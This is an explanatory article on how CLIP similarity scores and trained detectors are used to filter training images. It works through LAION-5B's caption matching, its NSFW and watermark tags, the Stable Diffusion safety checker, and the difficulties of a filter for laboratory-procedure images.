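# Text-prompt similarity with CLIP as a filter for laboratory and other technical images

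## How CLIP scores a picture against a sentence

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a pair of neural networks, one for images and one for text, that OpenAI published in 2021. Each network turns its input into a vector, a long list of numbers. If a sentence fits a picture, their vectors point in similar directions. Anyone can therefore type a description, compute its vector and rank a collection of pictures by how close their vectors are to it, without labelling any examples.

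People who assemble training data for AI models already use CLIP to sort billions of web images. They might also use it to find laboratory-procedure images, which show someone carrying out a step of laboratory work, and keep some of them out of a training set because a few laboratory skills could help someone cause harm. It is hard to do this without also removing ordinary pictures of instruments, workshops, white coats and school science rooms.

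### Why developers filter training images

OpenAI said in 2022 that it had removed violent and sexual pictures from the training data of DALL·E 2, its text-to-image model, because an image generator can draw what its training images show. The model learned from hundreds of millions of captioned web images. OpenAI set its filters to remove too much rather than too little, reasoning that it is much easier to teach a model more later than to make it forget. As a check, it trained two copies of an earlier generator, GLIDE, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. The filtered copy generally produced less explicit and graphic content, but it also drew almost nothing but men for the prompt "a ceo". The filters had cut the frequency of the word "woman" in the captions by 14% and of "man" by only 6%. A filter makes most of its mistakes on images that resemble its target, which for a laboratory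 filter would probably be photographs from chemistry teaching.

Some images are illegal to possess. LAION (2024), a non-profit that publishes web datasets, reissued LAION-5B after the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that the dataset contained links to suspected child sexual abuse material.

Filtering training data for dangerous technical knowledge is a newer practice, and most of the evidence about it comes from text. According to the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), OpenAI ran safety classifiers over that model's training data to catch, among other things, material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. For its image-generation datasets, the card lists only explicit content as a filtering target. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025), Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic trained language models from scratch with and without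 documents that a classifier had scored as harmful. Filtering reduced accuracy on a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing gives 25%, so this removed about a third of the accuracy above chance. Accuracy on the other benchmarks did not drop significantly. They filtered before training because methods that remove knowledge afterwards often leave it recoverable or damage other abilities.

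The case is stronger for developers who publish their model's weights, since users can then remove safeguards that the developer added late. The UK AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) makes this point about specialised scientific models. It is less clear how long the protection lasts. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a filtered language model with 6.9 billion parameters withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning meant to restore the missing knowledge. The protection was weaker in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), by Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues. Filtering made their models worse on the intended proteins and largely spared the rest, but fine-tuning on the removed data restored the lost performance for about 80 dollars of computing.

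Pictures are relevant here because an image model can now write and draw technical answers. For OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (September 2026), testers asked the model biology questions, had it render its reasoning and final answer inside an image, and graded the result. OpenAI applied an image version of its biological-risk policy to inputs and outputs even though the models stayed below its "High" threshold for biological risk. Filtering of training data has not gone as far. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes filters for sexual content and personal data, but leaves "tailored proactive detection for individual harms", which would include a filter for laboratory procedures, to future work.

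### How CLIP learns

In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), Radford, Kim and colleagues trained CLIP on 400 million image-text pairs from public web sources. To cover many subjects, they drew up 500,000 search terms, largely from English Wikipedia, and collected up to 20,000 pairs for each.

Training runs in batches of 32,768 pairs. The image network (the image encoder) processes every picture in the batch, and the text encoder processes every caption. A final layer in each gives the two outputs the same number of dimensions, and the program scales every vector to length 1. The resulting vector is the embedding of that picture or caption. The closeness of an image embedding $x$ and a text embedding $y$ is their cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

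$$\cos(x,y)=\frac{x\cdot y}{\lVert x\rVert\,\lVert y\rVert}$$

Both lengths are 1, so this is just the dot product $x\cdot y$. It can range from −1 to 1.

A batch of $N$ pairs allows $N^2$ pairings of a picture with a caption. $N$ of these are real. The other $N^2-N$, more than a billion at CLIP's batch size, are mismatches. The loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is

$$L=-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\log\frac{e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_i}}{\sum_j e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_j}}+\log\frac{e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_i}}{\sum_j e^{t\,x_j\cdot y_i}}\right)$$

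The left-hand fraction is a softmax, a formula that turns scores into probabilities that add up to 1. It gives the probability of picking the right caption for picture $i$ out of all the captions in the batch. The right-hand fraction gives the probability of picking the right picture for caption $i$. The loss falls when a matching pair becomes more similar or a mismatched pair becomes less similar, so training moves matching embeddings together and the others apart. The scale factor $t$ controls how sharply the probabilities change with small differences in similarity. CLIP learns $t$ along with its other parameters, starting near 14, and Radford and colleagues capped it at 100 to keep training stable.

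The captions in a training batch are mostly about unrelated things. When CLIP learns to match a photograph of a titration to its caption, the other captions are usually about things like sofas, dogs and football, and only occasionally about another procedure that uses glassware. CLIP therefore gets much more training in distinguishing laboratories from living rooms than in distinguishing one bench technique from another.

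The loss also stays the same if every similarity in the batch increases by the same amount, such as 0.1, because this multiplies the numerator and denominator of each fraction by the same factor, which cancels. Training therefore rewards scoring real pairs higher than mismatched ones, but it does not set a score above which a caption counts as correct.

SigLIP, which Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*, partly fixes this by treating each pairing as its own yes-or-no problem. It computes $t\,x\cdot y+b$, where $b$ is a learned offset, and converts the result to a probability without using the rest of the batch. Zhai and colleagues started $b$ at −10 because nearly all pairings in a batch are mismatches. The constant no longer cancels, so the score has a fixed reference point. The training label still records only whether the picture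 and the text came as a pair, which is a looser criterion than whether the text is true of the picture. People classifying images with SigLIP also typically go back to a softmax over the candidate labels, as *BiCLIP* (2026) describes. The successors do recognise images better overall. On ImageNet, the standard test with 1,000 categories, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2025) measured 77.0% for CLIP and 85.0% for SigLIP 2 in *Image Recognition with Vision and Language Embeddings of VLMs*.

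### Best of several prompts, or one prompt and a threshold

A prompt is the written description against which CLIP scores an image. The prompt score is the raw cosine similarity between the embeddings of the prompt and the image. CLIP combines text and image only in this one dot product, so a developer who has stored the embeddings of a billion images can try a new prompt on all of them without running the image encoder again, which is the main reason CLIP is appealing as a filter.

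One way to get a decision from the scores is to write several prompts and take the one that scores highest. The softmax then attaches a probability to each prompt $k$ out of $K$:

$$p_k=\frac{e^{100\,s_k}}{\sum_{l=1}^{K}e^{100\,s_l}}$$

where $s_k$ is the prompt score and 100 is the usual scale factor. Suppose an image scores 0.27 with "a person pipetting in a laboratory" and 0.24 with "a person cooking". The gap of 0.03 becomes 3 after scaling, and $e^3$ is about 20, so pipetting comes out twenty times as probable as cooking. Now add a third prompt, "a student measuring out a liquid", with a score of 0.28.

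| Prompt | Prompt score | Probability, two prompts | Probability, three prompts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a person pipetting in a laboratory | 0.27 | 0.95 | 0.27 |
| a person cooking | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| a student measuring out a liquid | 0.28 | – | 0.72 |

With the new prompt, the probability for pipetting drops from 0.95 to 0.27, although the image and its similarity to the pipetting prompt haven't changed. The softmax divides the probability between the two prompts even though both can be true, since a student who pipettes is measuring out a liquid. The probabilities also depend only on the differences between the scores, not on their general level. An image that scores 0.17 for pipetting and 0.14 for cooking also gets 0.95 for pipetting, but it could be an unrelated photograph, such as one of a car park.

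Tests by Radford and colleagues show that CLIP's choice depends on which captions it is offered. They gave CLIP 515 frames from surveillance cameras, with at least six captions for each, and it picked the right one 91.8% of the time. When they added a caption that was nearly right, such as one with the wrong colour of car, accuracy fell to 51.1%, and CLIP chose the nearly right caption for 40.7% of the images. In another test, they gave CLIP photographs of faces and a list of labels that included crime-related and non-human categories. CLIP put 35.0% of the children aged three to nine into one of those categories. Adding the label "child" to the list reduced that to 4.3%.

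The other way is to keep one prompt and flag every image with $\cos(x,y)\ge\tau$, where $\tau$ is a chosen threshold. The result doesn't depend on any other prompt. This is closer to what a filter needs, because nobody can list everything else a web image might show. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Recognition with Vision-Language Models* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) describes the ideal as a model that accepts any description and scores whether the image matches it, which is a harder task than choosing the best label from a list.

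The loss does not set the threshold $\tau$, so it has to be chosen separately. *Benchmarking CLIP for Zero-Shot Face and Periocular Gender Estimation* (2026) used CLIP to tell men from women, counting a score above zero as male. This threshold worked well on whole faces. On crops of the area around the eyes, women's scores were higher, and CLIP classified only 34% to 55% of the women correctly, depending on the prompt. Fitting a separate threshold for each prompt on labelled images raised accuracy for women to between 77% and 88%, but lowered it for men from about 98% to between 76% and 83%. A threshold that works for one prompt and one kind of picture can therefore work badly for others. A prompt-based filter thus needs some labelled images to set and check the threshold, even though the scoring needs none.

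A developer can combine the two methods by listing contrast prompts and setting a threshold on the softmax probability, but the appropriate threshold then depends on which prompts are listed.

The wording of a prompt affects the score. Radford and colleagues raised accuracy on ImageNet by 1.3 percentage points by writing "A photo of a {label}." instead of the bare label, and by another 3.5 by averaging the text embeddings of 80 differently worded prompts. The average is a single vector, so scoring an image against it takes no more computation than scoring against one prompt. A laboratory filter could average the embeddings of prompts such as "a student using a pipette" and "a close-up of a gloved hand with a pipette".

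### Three uses of CLIP in data curation

Reports that a dataset "was filtered with CLIP" can refer to quite different operations.

The most common CLIP filter is the caption-match filter, which compares each image with its own caption, usually the alt-text from the web page, and keeps the pair if the similarity is high enough. LAION-5B was filtered this way. The filter removes pairs with poorly matching captions, regardless of subject. It keeps a titration photograph captioned "titration of vinegar" but probably removes the same photograph if the caption is "IMG_2041".

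Filtering by prompt score compares every image with a description the developer wrote and ignores the image's own caption. This can select images by subject. It takes little compute, and the developer can change the target by editing a sentence.

A trained detector is a classifier fitted to labelled examples. It is often a small classifier that takes CLIP embeddings as input, so the embedding represents the image and the examples define the category. Radford and colleagues compared prompts with classifiers trained on the same embeddings. On average, prompts did as well as a simple classifier trained on four labelled examples per category, but the results varied widely between datasets. On some, one example per category was enough to beat the prompt, while on another it took an estimated 184. With the full training sets, the classifiers beat the prompts by 10 to 25 percentage points on most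 datasets.

That gap is a reason for developers to collect labels. OpenAI trained classifiers to filter the data for DALL·E 2. It started with a few hundred positive and negative examples per category, then had people label more images, including some the classifier had flagged and close neighbours of some it had missed. OpenAI also used a linear classifier on a small CLIP model to help estimate which sorts of image the filters had thinned out, so that it could give the remaining ones more weight. For the image-moderation model *SafeVision* (2025), researchers fine-tuned SigLIP on hand-collected images in ten unsafe categories and ran it over the 400 million images of LAION-400M. They then passed the results to four multimodal language models, which can answer questions about images, and kept an image only if all four agreed with the label.

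In the text experiments, Chen and colleagues found that a large language model given written instructions was the best of their classifiers on synthetic test documents. But when they added it as a second step to a classifier trained on labelled examples, the combined filter did not reduce hazardous knowledge at all. They suspect that harm is hard to define in a prompt and easier to convey through examples. Their prompts were far longer than CLIP's limit of a few dozen words.

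### What a laboratory filter would have to decide

"Find the laboratory images" could mean any of three things, and they differ a great deal in difficulty.

A prompt such as "a photo of a laboratory" has a fair chance of identifying pictures of laboratories, because benches, glassware and white coats fill the frame and web captions often name them. The prompt would also flag stock photographs of smiling scientists and catalogue pictures of fume hoods, which are ordinary technical images that the filter should leave alone.

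CLIP may have trouble telling similar laboratory procedures apart. A photograph of a student running a titration may differ from one of a student rinsing a burette only in a tap, a flask and perhaps the colour of a liquid. According to *Adapting Vision-Language Models from Iconic to Inclusive for Multi-Label Recognition Without Labels* (2026), CLIP is worst at recognising inconspicuous objects that usually appear beside something more prominent, because its scores follow the prominent thing. In most laboratory photographs, the prominent thing is a person.

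A picture often doesn't show whether a procedure serves a harmful purpose. Someone moving a clear liquid with a pipette looks the same whatever the liquid is and however it will be used. A developer could add the word "dangerous" to the prompt, but the score would then presumably be higher for pictures that web authors describe with that word, such as warning signs and people in protective suits. Text filters also have trouble identifying purpose, even with whole documents to work with. OpenAI wrote in the *GPT-4o System Card* that filtering alone "cannot address nuanced and context-specific harms". *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) calls filtering hard to get right for dual-use information, which has both harmless and harmful uses, but still favours it as the safer option while later safeguards remain weak. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that filtering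 seems to work better against broad domains of knowledge than against narrow behaviours. This is a reason to check only whether an image shows a laboratory, if the developer can accept losing so many harmless pictures.

How many that would be depends on four quantities. Call the images that the filter should catch the targets.

- Recall is the share of targets that the filter flags.
- The false-positive rate is the share of non-targets that it flags.
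- Precision is the share of flagged images that are targets.
- The base rate is the share of targets in the whole collection.

Lowering the threshold flags more of everything, so recall and the false-positive rate go up together. Precision follows from the other three. With recall $R$, false-positive rate $F$ and base rate $b$,

$$\text{precision}=\frac{R\,b}{R\,b+F\,(1-b)}$$

If 100 of 10,000 images show a titration, a base rate of 1%, a filter with 90% recall and a 5% false-positive rate flags 90 of the titrations and 495 of the other 9,900 images. Its precision is 90 out of 585, or about 15%. On a test set of 10,000 images that is half titrations, the same filter flags 4,500 titrations and 250 other images, for a precision of about 95%. Precision is higher only because the test set has more titrations to find and fewer other images to flag by mistake. Precision on a balanced benchmark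 is therefore a poor guide to precision on web data, where any single procedure is rare.

OpenAI's filters for DALL·E 2 show the same effect on a large scale. The company tuned them to miss as few rule-breaking images as possible, and they removed roughly 5% of the dataset, although most of the removed images broke no rules.

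## How LAION-5B used CLIP for caption matching, NSFW tags and watermark tags

LAION-5B is a list of 5.85 billion links to web images, each with its alt-text. LAION released it in March 2022 so that researchers outside a few large companies could train models like CLIP. Because LAION published its thresholds, training sets and computing costs, outsiders can follow the filtering step by step. LAION used CLIP to match images with their captions and later to score the images for sexual content. It also scored them for watermarks. Both scores come from trained detectors rather than prompts, although LAION used prompts to help find the training images.

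### From web pages to image-text pairs

In *LAION-5B*, Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) started with Common Crawl, a public web archive whose recent snapshots each hold around 3 billion pages. They collected the images that had alt-text and used an automatic language detector to sort the texts into English, other languages and "no language", which consists largely of short texts such as product and place names. About 300 small rented machines downloaded the images. LAION then dropped texts shorter than five characters, image files smaller than 5 kilobytes, oversized files and repeated addresses.

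LAION next filtered the pairs by how well each caption matched its image. It computed an embedding for each image and each text with ViT-B/32, a small version of CLIP that divides a picture of 224 by 224 pixels into 49 squares. (The larger ViT-L/14, which LAION used later, divides the same picture into 256.) For texts that were not in English, LAION used a multilingual version of the small model. It removed English pairs with a cosine similarity below 0.28 and all other pairs with a similarity below 0.26. This eliminated about 90% of some 50 billion candidates and left 2.32 billion pairs in English, 2.26 billion in other languages and 1.27 billion with no clear language.

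LAION chose both thresholds by inspecting test results by eye, according to the dataset's announcement, *LAION-5B* (Beaumont, 2022). These thresholds do not carry over to other models. DataComp, a later benchmark for methods of filtering image-text data, includes CommonPool, an unfiltered collection of 12.8 billion pairs. DataComp's makers kept the 30% of pairs with the highest similarity, which meant a threshold of 0.281 with ViT-B/32 but 0.243 with ViT-L/14, as *Who's in and who's out?* reports (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024). A developer who switched to ViT-L/14 and left the threshold at 0.28 would discard many more pairs.

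The share of candidates a threshold keeps also depends on the collection. Almost the same threshold on the same model kept 30% of CommonPool but only about 12% of LAION's candidates, though LAION's figure includes texts scored with the multilingual model.

Schuhmann and colleagues acknowledge that a model as small as ViT-B/32 may have kept some pairs whose image and text were barely related and removed some good ones. The larger models were not available when they began.

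### What caption matching discards

Hong and colleagues audited this kind of filter. They applied ViT-L/14 with the 0.243 threshold to a 12.8-million-pair subset of CommonPool, which left 3.84 million pairs. Then they compared the share of pairs that the filter kept for different languages, groups of people and websites.

English texts passed 48% of the time and made up about 36% of a random sample. Since the overall pass rate was 30%, texts in other languages must have passed about 20% of the time. The gap may be smaller in LAION-5B, because LAION used a multilingual model, while Hong and colleagues used the English one.

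Among images with a single face, the pass rate was 3.8 percentage points higher for those that Amazon's face-analysis software labelled male than for those it labelled female. This group had 42% more male-labelled than female-labelled images before filtering and 64% more afterwards. Texts that mentioned gay, lesbian or transgender people passed less often than texts with other identity words. The word "technology" was among those with the widest gap in favour of texts about men over texts about women.

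Pass rates varied widely by type of website. Stock-photo sites had the highest rate, about 20 points above the next category. The twenty individual sites with the highest pass rates were mostly stock-photo sites and online shops, but they also included Teachers Pay Teachers, where teachers sell worksheets to one another. Hong and colleagues caution that these are correlations. Some websites have better alt-text, and any filter that compares captions with pictures would favour them.

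The audit's website categories are too broad to isolate pictures of instruments or bench work, so the effect on technical images has to be inferred. Images with short or odd-looking text can still pass the filter. One of the random examples in the LAION-5B paper is a power tool whose alt-text consists of a brand, several part numbers and the words "Right Angle Depressed Center Wheel Grinder". Catalogue pictures of centrifuges and balances probably pass in the same way.

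A photograph on a university department's website is less likely to pass the caption-match filter if its alt-text is "Figure 3" or "Week 4 practical". Such text is common. Hong and colleagues cite a survey of the home pages of the million most popular websites, in which 22.1% of images had no alt-text and 10.9% of those with alt-text had something uninformative, such as "blank". LAION never collected images without alt-text, and the filter would probably remove most of those with uninformative alt-text.

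The laboratory images left in LAION-5B are therefore likely to include more stock photographs, product images and teaching materials with full English captions, and fewer bench photographs that researchers and students took for their own use. A laboratory prompt tested on LAION-5B could do worse on a collection that was not filtered with CLIP, because CLIP had already matched the LAION-5B images to their captions.

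Such collections are now more common because developers can replace bad captions instead of discarding the images. *MONET* (Aubin, Quintana and colleagues, 2026) describes a training set of 103.8 million images with new captions written by several multimodal language models. One source was 9.6 million Flickr photographs without captions, and 8 million of those reached the final dataset. With this method, a bench photograph called "IMG_2041" can stay in the training data and gain an accurate description, so a filter that works by subject has more of these images to check.

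### The search for illegal images

LAION also used the CLIP embeddings of images and texts to remove illegal content during collection. Schuhmann and colleagues describe this step in one sentence and give no threshold or error rate.

LAION's NSFW detector failed to tag some images of child sexual abuse. Hong and colleagues recount that the 2023 Stanford audit identified thousands of such images through the links in LAION-5B. The auditor relied partly on hashes, digital fingerprints that match copies of images already known to be illegal. LAION withdrew the dataset in December 2023 and released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, in 2024.

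As a safety check for MONET, Aubin and colleagues kept an image from the English part of LAION-5B only if it also appeared in Re-LAION-2B-en-safe, the new version's vetted English release. This removed 1.29 million images, far more than the thousands that the audit found, so the vetted release must also leave out a good deal of other material.

Hong and colleagues conclude that neural networks cannot guarantee the removal of such images and that developers also need other methods. Hashes are one such method, but they would do little for a laboratory filter because they only match copies of particular files, and anyone with the equipment can take a new photograph of a titration. A laboratory filter would depend on models that generalise from examples or descriptions, and a developer should expect it to miss some target images.

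### One slow step, then cheap prompts

After the caption-match filter, LAION downloaded the remaining images again and embedded them with ViT-L/14. This model processed 312 images a second on one Nvidia A100, a graphics processor (GPU) for data centres, while the smaller ViT-B/32 processed 1,800. At 312 images a second, 5.85 billion images take about 5,200 GPU-hours. LAION used 32 GPUs and finished in a week.

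The resulting embeddings take up 9 terabytes, with 768 numbers for each image. Scoring the whole collection against a new prompt takes one dot product per image, or about 4.5 trillion multiplications, which a single GPU can do in seconds. Reading the embeddings from storage takes longer, about half an hour at 5 gigabytes a second.

LAION also built a compressed 800-gigabyte index for finding the images closest to a prompt without searching the whole collection. Visitors to its website could type a description and see the best matches almost at once. Such an index is useful for finding examples, but a filter would use the full embeddings because it needs a score for every image, including doubtful ones far down the ranking.

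Newer models that can describe a picture in detail need much more compute per image than CLIP. Aubin and colleagues used about 79% of MONET's 175,000 GPU-hours to generate new captions, or nearly five GPU-seconds for each image in the final dataset. Embedding an image with ViT-L/14 takes about 0.003 seconds. The GPUs were different and each image received several captions, but the gap is still more than a thousandfold. This is a reason to filter a large collection with CLIP before running a more capable model on the remaining images.

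### The NSFW tag

LAION tagged most of the offensive images and left them in the dataset, so that researchers could study them and users could set their own limits. Each image has a score from 0 to 1 for being "not safe for work" (NSFW), which here means pornographic or sexualised.

LAION trained a detector for the NSFW tag and used text prompts only to collect examples for it. It already had the CLIP embeddings, so it could easily have scored every image by its similarity to a phrase such as "a pornographic picture". The safety checker that came with the image generator Stable Diffusion does work from text prompts.

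LAION searched LAION-400M, its earlier, smaller dataset, for images whose embeddings were close to those of keywords from five classes. Three classes were unsafe ("porn", "hentai" and "sexy") and two were safe ("neutral" and "drawing"). LAION added safe drawings and paintings from two art collections, one of which also supplied explicit drawings for the "hentai" class. The final set had 682,550 images: 369,507 neutral, 207,969 porn, 39,026 drawings, 37,914 sexy and 28,134 hentai.

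The detector is a small neural network that takes a ViT-L/14 embedding and returns the score. Schuhmann (2022), in *CLIP-based-NSFW-Detector*, warns that people had not checked all of the training labels, so the training data cannot be used as a test set. For testing, LAION labelled 3,000 other images by hand, balanced between the classes. The detector classified 96.1% of them correctly. A version for embeddings from the smaller ViT-B/32 model reached 96.0% accuracy, so the larger CLIP model made almost no difference.

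Before the released CLIP-based detector, LAION trained an EfficientNet, an image classifier that works directly from pixels. The two detectors' results are easy to confuse. Schuhmann and colleagues introduce the 682,000 images as training data for the CLIP-based detector but then describe training the EfficientNet on them, so LAION may have used the same set for both.

| | Earlier detector | Released detector |
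| --- | --- | --- |
| Input | the image itself | its ViT-L/14 embedding |
| Test set | 5,000 images, 1,000 from each class | 3,000 images, balanced |
| Result | flagged 96.45% of unsafe images and 7.96% of safe ones | classified 96.1% of images correctly |

The 96.45% is the earlier detector's recall and the 7.96% is its false-positive rate, so neither is directly comparable to the released detector's 96.1% accuracy. On a test set that was half unsafe, those rates would give an accuracy of about 94.2%, slightly below 96.1%, though the two detectors were tested on different images. The released detector also has the practical advantage of being able to score billions of images from stored embeddings without opening the image files.

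The detector's accuracy alone doesn't determine its false-positive rate. An accuracy of 96.1% on 3,000 images means 117 mistakes. The false-positive rate would be zero if all of the mistakes were on unsafe images, and 7.8% if half of the images were safe and all of the mistakes were on those. On the full dataset, the detector flagged 2.9% of the English images at a threshold of 0.5, so its false-positive rate on web images could not have been much above 3%, even if every flag was wrong. That range is still wide, because one percent of LAION-5B is more than 50 million images.

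Someone building a laboratory filter could copy this procedure. They would search an index with prompts such as "a student titrating at a bench" and "a close-up of a hand on a burette tap", and treat the results as provisional positive examples. They would also collect similar-looking negative examples, such as a bartender measuring a drink or a catalogue photograph of a burette, much as LAION collected safe paintings and drawings. They would then train a small network on the stored embeddings and test it on images that people had labelled. The prompts would need to be only roughly right, because the network can learn details that a short phrase leaves out from many examples.

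The weakness is that the training set contains only images that the prompts retrieve. If CLIP scores a dim phone photograph of a titration as a poor match for the word "titration", the search will not return it, and the detector may never learn to recognise such pictures. OpenAI's method for DALL·E 2 partly addressed this problem by searching for close neighbours of images that the classifier had missed.

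LAION also ran an existing classifier, Q16, on the images to tag a wider range of inappropriate content, such as weapons and violence. Like the NSFW detector, Q16 uses CLIP embeddings. Schuhmann and colleagues note that it may also tag Halloween costumes and pictures from films, games and comics. A filter for dangerous laboratory work could similarly mistag film stills of mad scientists.

### The watermark tag

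Image generators learn to draw the watermarks in their training images. A LAION contributor ran into this problem with the public version of OpenAI's GLIDE, which could not draw people because OpenAI had removed them from its training data. The contributor restored the ability to draw people by training the model further on LAION-5B, an early sign that later training can undo the filtering of images as well as text. But the new model also produced watermarks. Another round of training, on a mixture of LAION-5B and three smaller datasets, reduced them.

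LAION again used prompts to collect many of the training images for its watermark detector. Beaumont describes a set of about 90,000 images, half of them watermarked. Most of the watermarked images came from searches of LAION-400M for phrases such as "cat watermark" and "landscape watermark". The other half came from Open Images, a public collection of photographs, and from searches for pictures that contain writing but no watermark, such as slides and memes. LAION included the pictures with writing so that the detector would not treat all writing as a watermark.

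LAION then tried to build a test set, but people could not agree on whether to label small transparent text at the bottom of a picture as a watermark. The team eventually picked a model by shared judgement, and Beaumont describes it as "good" at spotting obvious watermarks like those on stock photographs.

LAION's documents are inconsistent about how the watermark detector works. In an appendix, Schuhmann and colleagues list both the NSFW tag and the watermark tag as computed from CLIP embeddings. Beaumont's announcement has the same line, but elsewhere it calls only the NSFW detector "clip based" and names a separate program for watermarks. LAION (2022) published that program's code with its own model file and example script. A companion repository, LAION's *watermark-detection* (2021), provides data and tools for training a watermark classifier. The appendix line is therefore probably a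 loose summary, with the watermark scores coming from a separate model. That model is a trained detector and not a prompt score, though the repositories' descriptions don't specify whether it takes pixels or embeddings as input.

Lee, Hong and colleagues (2025) later tested LAION's watermark scores in *How Do Data Owners Say No?*. They labelled 1,308 random images from LAION-5B by hand and found watermarks on 176 (13.5%). At a threshold of 0.5, the scores had a recall of 51% and a precision of 34%, which means the detector found 90 of the 176 watermarked images and also flagged 174 clean ones. Other thresholds would not have helped much, because a random watermarked image scores higher than a random clean one only 74% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

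Part of the problem may be the definition of a watermark. Lee and colleagues asked two multimodal language models to find watermarks and told them to count an author's name in a corner as one. If they labelled the 1,308 images by the same rule, the detector had to find things that LAION's team might not have called watermarks. LAION's method of collecting examples could also have contributed, since a search for "cat watermark" probably returns pictures with large, obvious marks across the middle.

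But other watermark detectors had trouble too. Lee and colleagues tested another developer's detector on a standard test set, where half of the images had watermarks, and on 955 random images from CommonPool, where 11% did. Its precision dropped from 97% to 43%, partly because watermarks were rarer in the second set. Recall, which does not depend on how rare watermarks are, fell from 96% to 52%. Lee and colleagues found that such detectors tend to flag any picture with text in it.

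The COYO team, which built another large web dataset, had reached a similar verdict in 2022. In *Watermark detection model*, LAION's robvanvolt (2022) asked about COYO's watermark detector. A COYO team member replied that they had tried LAION's detector and found it unsuitable, and that the criteria for a watermark are very vague. The team trained a larger model on more data, including LAION's, and it performed about 10% better.

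The NSFW detector is a useful comparison, although LAION tested it only on its own balanced set. Sexual content usually fills much of the picture, and people largely agree on the clear cases. A watermark can be small and faint and can lie over any subject, and people disagree about what counts as one. Images of laboratory procedures share some features with both. The bench and the white coat are large and easy to recognise, but the step under way may show only in the position of a hand or a tap. People would also have to agree on whether rinsing a flask or posing with a pipette counts as carrying out a procedure. A developer would do well to have several people label the same few hundred images before training a detector, because no test can show a detector to be more accurate than its labels.

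### Use in 2026

LAION's NSFW detector is still available through NeMo Curator, NVIDIA's toolkit for preparing training data, which has a filter that downloads the detector and runs it on CLIP ViT-L/14 embeddings. As of July 2026, NVIDIA's documentation page *NSFW Filter* gives a default threshold of 0.5 and advises users to look at a sample of scores from their own data before choosing a threshold. The download is only about 20 megabytes because the detector works on embeddings that CLIP has already computed.

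Other developers have switched to different NSFW detectors. For MONET, Aubin and colleagues used two public detectors and one of their own, and removed an image if any of the three flagged it. This lets fewer unsafe images through but combines the false alarms of all three. The filter removed 1.19 million images, some of which were only mildly unsafe or not clearly unsafe. Near its threshold, one of the detectors flagged nude sculptures and paintings. As a final check, they took a small set of NSFW images, inspected their 100 nearest neighbours in the remaining data and found nothing harmful.

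They used LAION's watermark detector to supplement their own, despite its poor record. Their own detector removed 2.7 million images, and LAION's removed about 660,000 more.

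## The Stable Diffusion safety checker, a filter built on text prompts

Stable Diffusion is a text-to-image model that became public in mid-2022. The company Hugging Face distributes it through its Diffusers software library, together with a safety checker that replaces generated pictures that seem sexual with black ones. The checker uses CLIP to score each picture against stored text prompts, whereas LAION's NSFW detector learned from labelled images. The safety checker is probably the most widely deployed filter that decides by prompt score.

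The checker was built for generated pictures, but its method works on any image. LAION used a similar approach to filter LAION-400M, according to *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering* (Leu, Nakashima and Garcia, 2024).

### How the checker decides

The Hugging Face code contains 17 text embeddings, one for each unwanted concept, each with its own threshold. The checker embeds the image with CLIP ViT-L/14 and computes its cosine similarity to all 17 embeddings. If any similarity exceeds its threshold, the user gets a black image.

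Three more embeddings stand for "special care" concepts, which also have their own thresholds. A picture that exceeds one of these is not blocked for that reason alone. Instead, the checker adds 0.01 to the picture's 17 ordinary scores, which has the same effect as lowering all 17 thresholds by 0.01. With $c_k$ for the ordinary concepts and $\tau_k$ for their thresholds, the checker blocks a picture $x$ if

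$$\max_k\left(\cos(x,c_k)-\tau_k\right)+a>0$$

where $a$ is 0.01 if a special-care concept matches and 0 otherwise. Suppose a concept has a threshold of 0.20 and a picture scores 0.195. The picture normally passes, but a special-care match raises the score to 0.205 and the checker blocks it.

The developers published very little about how they chose the concepts and thresholds. Most fields in CompVis' *Model Card for stable-diffusion-safety-checker* read "More information needed". The code stores the concepts as numeric embeddings instead of words, but researchers reverse-engineered them and found sexual terms, according to Boykis (2022) in *Some notes on the Stable Diffusion safety filter*.

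Boykis tried to generate a picture of dolphins and got a black image. The safety checker computes a separate score for each concept but returns only a yes or no, so the user cannot tell which concept caused the block. When filtering a dataset this way, it helps to keep the individual scores, because they show which prompts cause false alarms.

### Why each concept has its own threshold

A score of 0.22 can be high for one prompt and ordinary for another. Half of CLIP's loss compares different pictures for the same caption, and is unchanged if the caption's similarity to every picture rises by the same amount. The other half compares different captions for the same picture, so it discourages captions that score high with everything. But it acts only on training captions, and a short term chosen for a filter may behave differently.

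Suppose ordinary photographs have an average CLIP similarity of 0.15 to "a burette clamped above a flask" and 0.19 to "science class", and both sets of scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.02.

| Prompt | Average score | Flagged at a shared threshold of 0.22 | Separate threshold | Flagged at the separate threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a burette clamped above a flask | 0.15 | 1 in 4,300 | 0.21 | 1 in 740 |
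| science class | 0.19 | 1 in 15 | 0.25 | 1 in 740 |

When the target is rare, a developer can set such thresholds by scoring a random sample of unlabelled images, since nearly all of them will be non-targets. Measuring recall still requires labelled examples of the target.

The checker flags a picture if any concept matches, so adding a concept can add flags but not remove any. It has no contrast prompts that could clear a picture. A photograph of a donut would presumably score much higher with "a donut" than with any sexual term, but the checker doesn't compare the two.

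A picture also passes if nobody wrote a prompt for what it shows. The 17 concepts are sexual, so a violent picture passes unless it scores high with one of them. Adding a prompt is easy once someone notices that it is missing. *Zero-Shot Image Moderation in Google Ads with LLM-Assisted Textual Descriptions* (2024) describes a way to find more missing prompts in advance. Policy experts write descriptions of forbidden images with help from a language model, which can also describe images that people have labelled as violations. The system then compares new advertisements with these descriptions.

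### What it flags by mistake

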